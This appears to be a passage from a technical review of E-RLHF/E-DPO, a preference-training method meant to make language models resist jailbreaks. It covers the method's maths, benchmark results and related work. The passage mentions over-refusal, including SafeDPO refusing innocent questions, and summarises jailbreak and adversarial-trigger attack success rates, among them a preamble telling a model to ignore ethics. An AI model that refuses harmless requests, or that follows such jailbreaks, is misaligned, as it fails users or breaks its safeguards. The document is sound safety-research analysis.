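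In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off as the number of queries increased. For a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the best of the three filters in their main comparison cut the rate from 42% with one query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%. But the researchers used keyword rules to decide which outputs were harmful, and their filters also scored answers largely by keywords, so the plateau may partly reflect what such rules miss or wrongly flag. They say they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

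### How well do aligned models resist?

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models against adversarial triggers, strings of text that an automatic search finds and adds to a request. The six models that had received safety training with a preference method (RLHF or DPO) were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimised on the model under attack. Models that had only been fine-tuned on examples often refused plain harmful requests but were highly susceptible to the triggers.

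In the terms of Theorem 2, both groups could look safe under a plain request, but this attacker could jailbreak the fine-tuned models and mostly could not jailbreak the preference-trained ones. That result is compatible with the theorem but hard to reconcile with a general claim that RLHF can't prevent jailbreaks. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and several of the preference-trained ones had also gone through extensive testing by human attackers, so preference training may not be the only reason they resisted. Resistance to triggers also does not imply resistance to other kinds of jailbreak.

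Newer models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. It also finds that when a model works as an agent, planning and using tools over many steps, its plans, memory and actions may be unsafe even if a filter makes the final response safe. Such a model would count as safe under Theorem 2, which applies only to the final response.

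## How does E-RLHF change training, and how much does it help?

E-RLHF changes the RLHF objective's KL term, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Su and colleagues blame this term for the harmful answers that remain after alignment. When a prompt is harmful, they give the reference model a safer one instead.

### The cost of drifting

For each training prompt x, standard RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

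average reward r(x, e) − β × KL[p_LM(x) ‖ p_ref(x)].

The average runs over the answers e that the model gives, p_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. (Su and colleagues have the sign of the KL term right in the preprint, but the main text of the NeurIPS version reverses it, which would reward drift.) The best possible solution has a simple form:

p*(e|x) = p_ref(e|x) × exp(r(x, e)/β) / Z(x),

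where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability, however low its (finite) reward. Supervised fine-tuning does not remove harmful answers from the reference model, so the KL term passes them on. Hence the claim by Su and colleagues that this regularization "is exactly the problem for safety".

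How much of the reference model's harmful behavior the trained model keeps depends on β. Suppose that safe answers earn one point more reward than harmful ones and that β is 0.5. The optimal model's odds of giving a safe answer are then e², or about 7.4, times the reference model's. If the reference model gives harmful answers 90% of the time, the optimal model still gives them 55% of the time. A model that never gave them would raise its average reward by 0.9 but incur a larger KL penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.1), or about 1.15.

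### A safer prompt for the reference model

For a harmful prompt, E-RLHF replaces p_ref(x) in the objective with p_ref(x_s), where x_s is a safer version of the prompt. The model being trained still receives the original prompt. E-RLHF leaves harmless prompts unchanged.

Su and colleagues suggest two ways to write x_s. One is to rewrite each prompt individually, so that a prompt asking for bomb-making instructions becomes one asking how to reject such a request. The other, which they use in their experiments, is to put the same sentence in front of every harmful prompt: "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:".

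The best solution has the same form, but with p_ref(e|x_s) replacing p_ref(e|x). If the prefix lowers the reference model's share of harmful answers from 90% to 30%, the best solution produces harmful answers 5.5% of the time instead of 55%. A model that never produces them now incurs a KL penalty of only 0.18.

At β = 0.1, however, training multiplies the odds of a safe answer by about 22,000, and harmful answers fall to 0.04% under RLHF and 0.002% under E-RLHF. The prefix still divides the odds of a harmful answer by 21, but harmful answers are already rare without it. Developers could also get the 21-fold reduction at β = 0.5 without a prefix, by raising the reward gap from 1 to about 2.5. The advantage of E-RLHF is that it leaves β unchanged for harmless prompts, where staying close to the reference model helps to preserve useful behaviour. However, it needs a reference model that responds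 to the prefix. If the prefix lowered the reference model's rate of harmful answers only from 90% to 85%, the best solution at β = 0.5 would still give harmful answers 43% of the time.

### The DPO version

The experiments use E-DPO, which needs no separate reward model. DPO assumes that people prefer answer e_w to answer e_l with probability σ(r(x, e_w) − r(x, e_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. One can solve the formula for p* to get the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, and Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a pair with a better answer e_w and a worse answer e_l, the E-DPO loss is

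−log σ( β log [p_LM(e_w|x) / p_ref(e_w|x_s)] − β log [p_LM(e_l|x) / p_ref(e_l|x_s)] ).

With x in place of x_s, this is ordinary DPO. The expression inside σ can be rearranged as

β × ( log [p_LM(e_w|x) / p_LM(e_l|x)] − log [p_ref(e_w|x_s) / p_ref(e_l|x_s)] ).

The first logarithm measures how strongly the trained model favours the better answer. The second is a fixed margin for each pair that the first has to exceed, and it is the only term E-DPO changes.

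Suppose an annotator prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. With the plain prompt, the reference model is nine times as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal. With the prefix, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of the refusal. If β is 0.5 and the model being trained is now equally likely to give either answer, σ is 75% under ordinary DPO, and the remaining 25% is the weight on further training towards the refusal. Under E-DPO, σ is 40%, so the weight is 60%. If the annotator had instead preferred the harmful answer, the weight on training towards it would be 75% under DPO and 40% under E-DPO. On harmful prompts, E-DPO therefore learns more when annotators prefer the refusal and less when they prefer the harmful answer.

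This may describe the benefit better than the formula for p* does. If the training data always favour the safe answer, then whatever the margin, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model's preference for that answer grows, without limit. In that case, E-DPO changes how strongly training pushes the model at each point, but DPO and E-DPO would reach the same result if training never stopped.

Su and colleagues also connect E-RLHF with context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021. This technique trains a model to respond to a bare prompt as it would if a helpful text came before the prompt. Meta used it with safety prefixes when training Llama 2. If every answer earned the same reward, E-RLHF with a fixed prefix would train the model toward the same result on harmful prompts, because only the KL term would matter and the best solution would be to copy the prefixed reference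 model. (The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in context distillation, but both are zero when the copy is perfect.) E-RLHF therefore combines context distillation and preference training in one step, which is a good reason to expect it to work even without the paper's theorems.

### Does the change follow from the theory?

In their slides, Su and colleagues call E-RLHF "a fix inspired by the theory". The formal link is Proposition C.1, which states that E-RLHF removes any harmful answer that the reference model can give to x but not to x_s, and adds any safe answer that the reference model can give to x_s but not to x. They conclude from this that the safety zone expands.

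For an ordinary language model, neither kind of answer exists, because the model gives every text some probability after every prompt. The proposition is therefore true but has no answers to apply to. E-RLHF can still make harmful answers rarer, as in the fall from 55% to 5.5%. In the terms of Theorem 2, this moves the model deeper into the safety zone without changing the zone's size.

The prefix causes a second difficulty. Rewriting a request for a bomb recipe as a request for help with refusing changes the concept, so by Assumption 2.1 it may change the possible answers, though the model may then give advice on how to turn someone down instead of refusing. But adding a sentence about community guidelines looks like a change of query, much like the imaginary-world preamble in the paper's example, and a new query cannot add possible answers. If the safety sentence instead belongs to the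 concept, then an attacker's preamble telling the model to ignore ethics seems to belong to it too.

### The main experiment

Su and colleagues started from a publicly available Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. *Breaking Jailbreaks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this model had already been through constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. The researchers then trained it with DPO and with E-DPO on two public preference datasets, one general and one about harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 10, and added the safety prefix to those that scored 6 or more.

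They tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, an older collection. They used eleven attack types, including the plain request. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, and the table shows the average across all eleven types. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness on a scale up to 10.

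| Model | HarmBench ASR | AdvBench ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 44.47 | 40.09 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.00 | 28.40 | 6.9 |
| E-DPO | 36.95 | 20.89 | 6.7 |

E-DPO lowers the average attack success rate by about 5 percentage points on HarmBench and 7.5 on AdvBench compared with DPO, which are relative reductions of 12% and 26%. On HarmBench, E-DPO does better than DPO against all eleven attack types. On AdvBench, it does better against nine and ties on the other two, one of which is the plain request, where both score zero.

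DPO was a weak baseline, though. On HarmBench, the DPO model was more vulnerable than the reference model to five of the eleven attack types. The E-DPO model is also far from safe. It gives harmful answers to 23.5% of HarmBench's requests even without an attack, and the most successful attack works 51% of the time.

### Which prefix, and on which prompts?

The researchers tried four prefixes, and the table reports results for the one that did best on these same two benchmarks. The weakest prefix, which asks for a responsible and ethical answer, gave a HarmBench average of 41.90, practically the same as DPO, and an AdvBench score of 28.98, slightly worse than DPO's 28.40. Su and colleagues write that the method's performance depends on the prefix to some extent "but never fails", which does not fit the AdvBench result. Averaged over the four prefixes, the gain over DPO is about 2.5 points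 on HarmBench and 3.1 on AdvBench, at most half the gain shown in the table. Someone who picked a sensible prefix without first testing it on the benchmarks should expect gains closer to these averages.

ASR falls steadily on both benchmarks from the weakest prefix to the strongest, while the MT-Bench scores are 6.9, 6.9, 6.8 and 6.7. The MT-Bench differences are tiny, but they suggest that a more effective prefix slightly reduces helpfulness.

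In another test, the researchers put the prefixes on all training prompts, including harmless ones. The headline prefix then gave averages of 43.27 and 31.54, worse than ordinary DPO. All four prefixes did worse on both benchmarks than when used only on harmful prompts. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the change should be confined to harmful prompts, which seems right as practical advice. But the formula for p* gives each prompt its own best solution, so changing the harmless prompts should not affect the harmful ones. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, and training on one affects the others. Perhaps the prefix works partly by making the model treat harmful prompts differently from the rest, and that difference disappears when every prompt has the prefix.

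The researchers used a fifth prefix, which asks for a response that is both safe and helpful, on every prompt. The HarmBench average fell to 40.66, a small improvement on DPO, and the MT-Bench score rose by 0.1.

The gains were smaller with LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. E-DPO, again with the best of the four prefixes, lowered the averages from 40.74 to 39.00 on HarmBench and from 27.00 to 23.73 on AdvBench.

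The last variation keeps the fully trained models and adds Mistral's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. On HarmBench, the average fell from 42.00 to 35.80 for DPO and from 36.95 to 30.70 for E-DPO. E-DPO kept nearly the same advantage over DPO with the prompt as without it, which counts in its favor. However, adding the system prompt to the DPO model lowered the average slightly more than E-DPO training did, and it requires no training.

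### How firm are the results?

The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars. In the NeurIPS checklist, Su and colleagues explain that they always use the model's most probable next token, which "naturally leads to zero variance". This removes the randomness in a finished model's replies to a fixed prompt, but not in training, in attacks that search for a prompt, or in the choice of test requests. With 100 requests, a single ASR of 38% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The averages are steadier, and the agreement across attack types makes it unlikely that the headline gain is pure chance. But switching ordinary DPO from full training to LoRA, a change with no safety purpose, also lowered the averages, by 1.3 and 1.4 points, so differences of that size between prefixes may not be meaningful.

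The experiments also don't test for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. MT-Bench measures the quality of answers to general questions, so it can't substitute for such a test. The omission matters particularly for E-DPO because, if GPT-3.5 wrongly labels an innocent question about household chemicals as harmful, the method anchors the model to a more cautious response.

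### Later changes to preference training

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that downside can be. Its method uses data in which every answer is labeled safe or unsafe. If the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, the method swaps the two, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then adds a fixed margin, Δ, to every comparison between a safe answer and an unsafe one.

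E-DPO also works through a margin. In the earlier example, the prefix has the same effect on the loss as a Δ of about 1.5. Developers choose Δ directly, whereas E-DPO's margin depends on how the prefix affects the reference model. Kim and colleagues found that the margin was the less important part of their method. With Δ at zero, swapping and dropping pairs already made the model very safe, whereas ordinary DPO with the margin added produced a less safe model. Their dataset contains many pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer, so the finding may not hold for other data. If it does, developers using E-DPO might gain more from checking which answers are labelled as preferred in their data than from looking for a better prefix.

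On held-out requests from the dataset used for training, about 97% of SafeDPO's answers were harmless according to an automatic scoring model, and 100% according to GPT-4. Human annotators judged 94.3% of a smaller sample harmless. But SafeDPO also refused more innocent questions on XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill someone in a video game. It wholly or partly refused 12.4% of them, compared with 4% for ordinary DPO trained on harmlessness preferences. These figures can't be compared with E-DPO's, because the main SafeDPO tests use plain requests instead of jailbreak attacks, and Kim and colleagues don't include E-DPO among the six methods they compare with SafeDPO.

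*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the case where the model has no safe answers to learn from. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The comparison gives no signal if all the answers are equally unsafe, but if some are less bad than others, training may reinforce one that is still unsafe. The paper proposes adding a complete safe response, including its reasoning, for each harmful prompt and training the model to make that response more probable.

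E-RLHF relies on the prefix to bring out safe behaviour that the reference model already has, so it can do little for a model that ignores the prefix. A written target avoids this weakness, but someone or something has to write it. Su and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by using the safer prompts to produce additional preference data for ordinary RLHF. They left this for future work, along with rewriting each harmful prompt individually.
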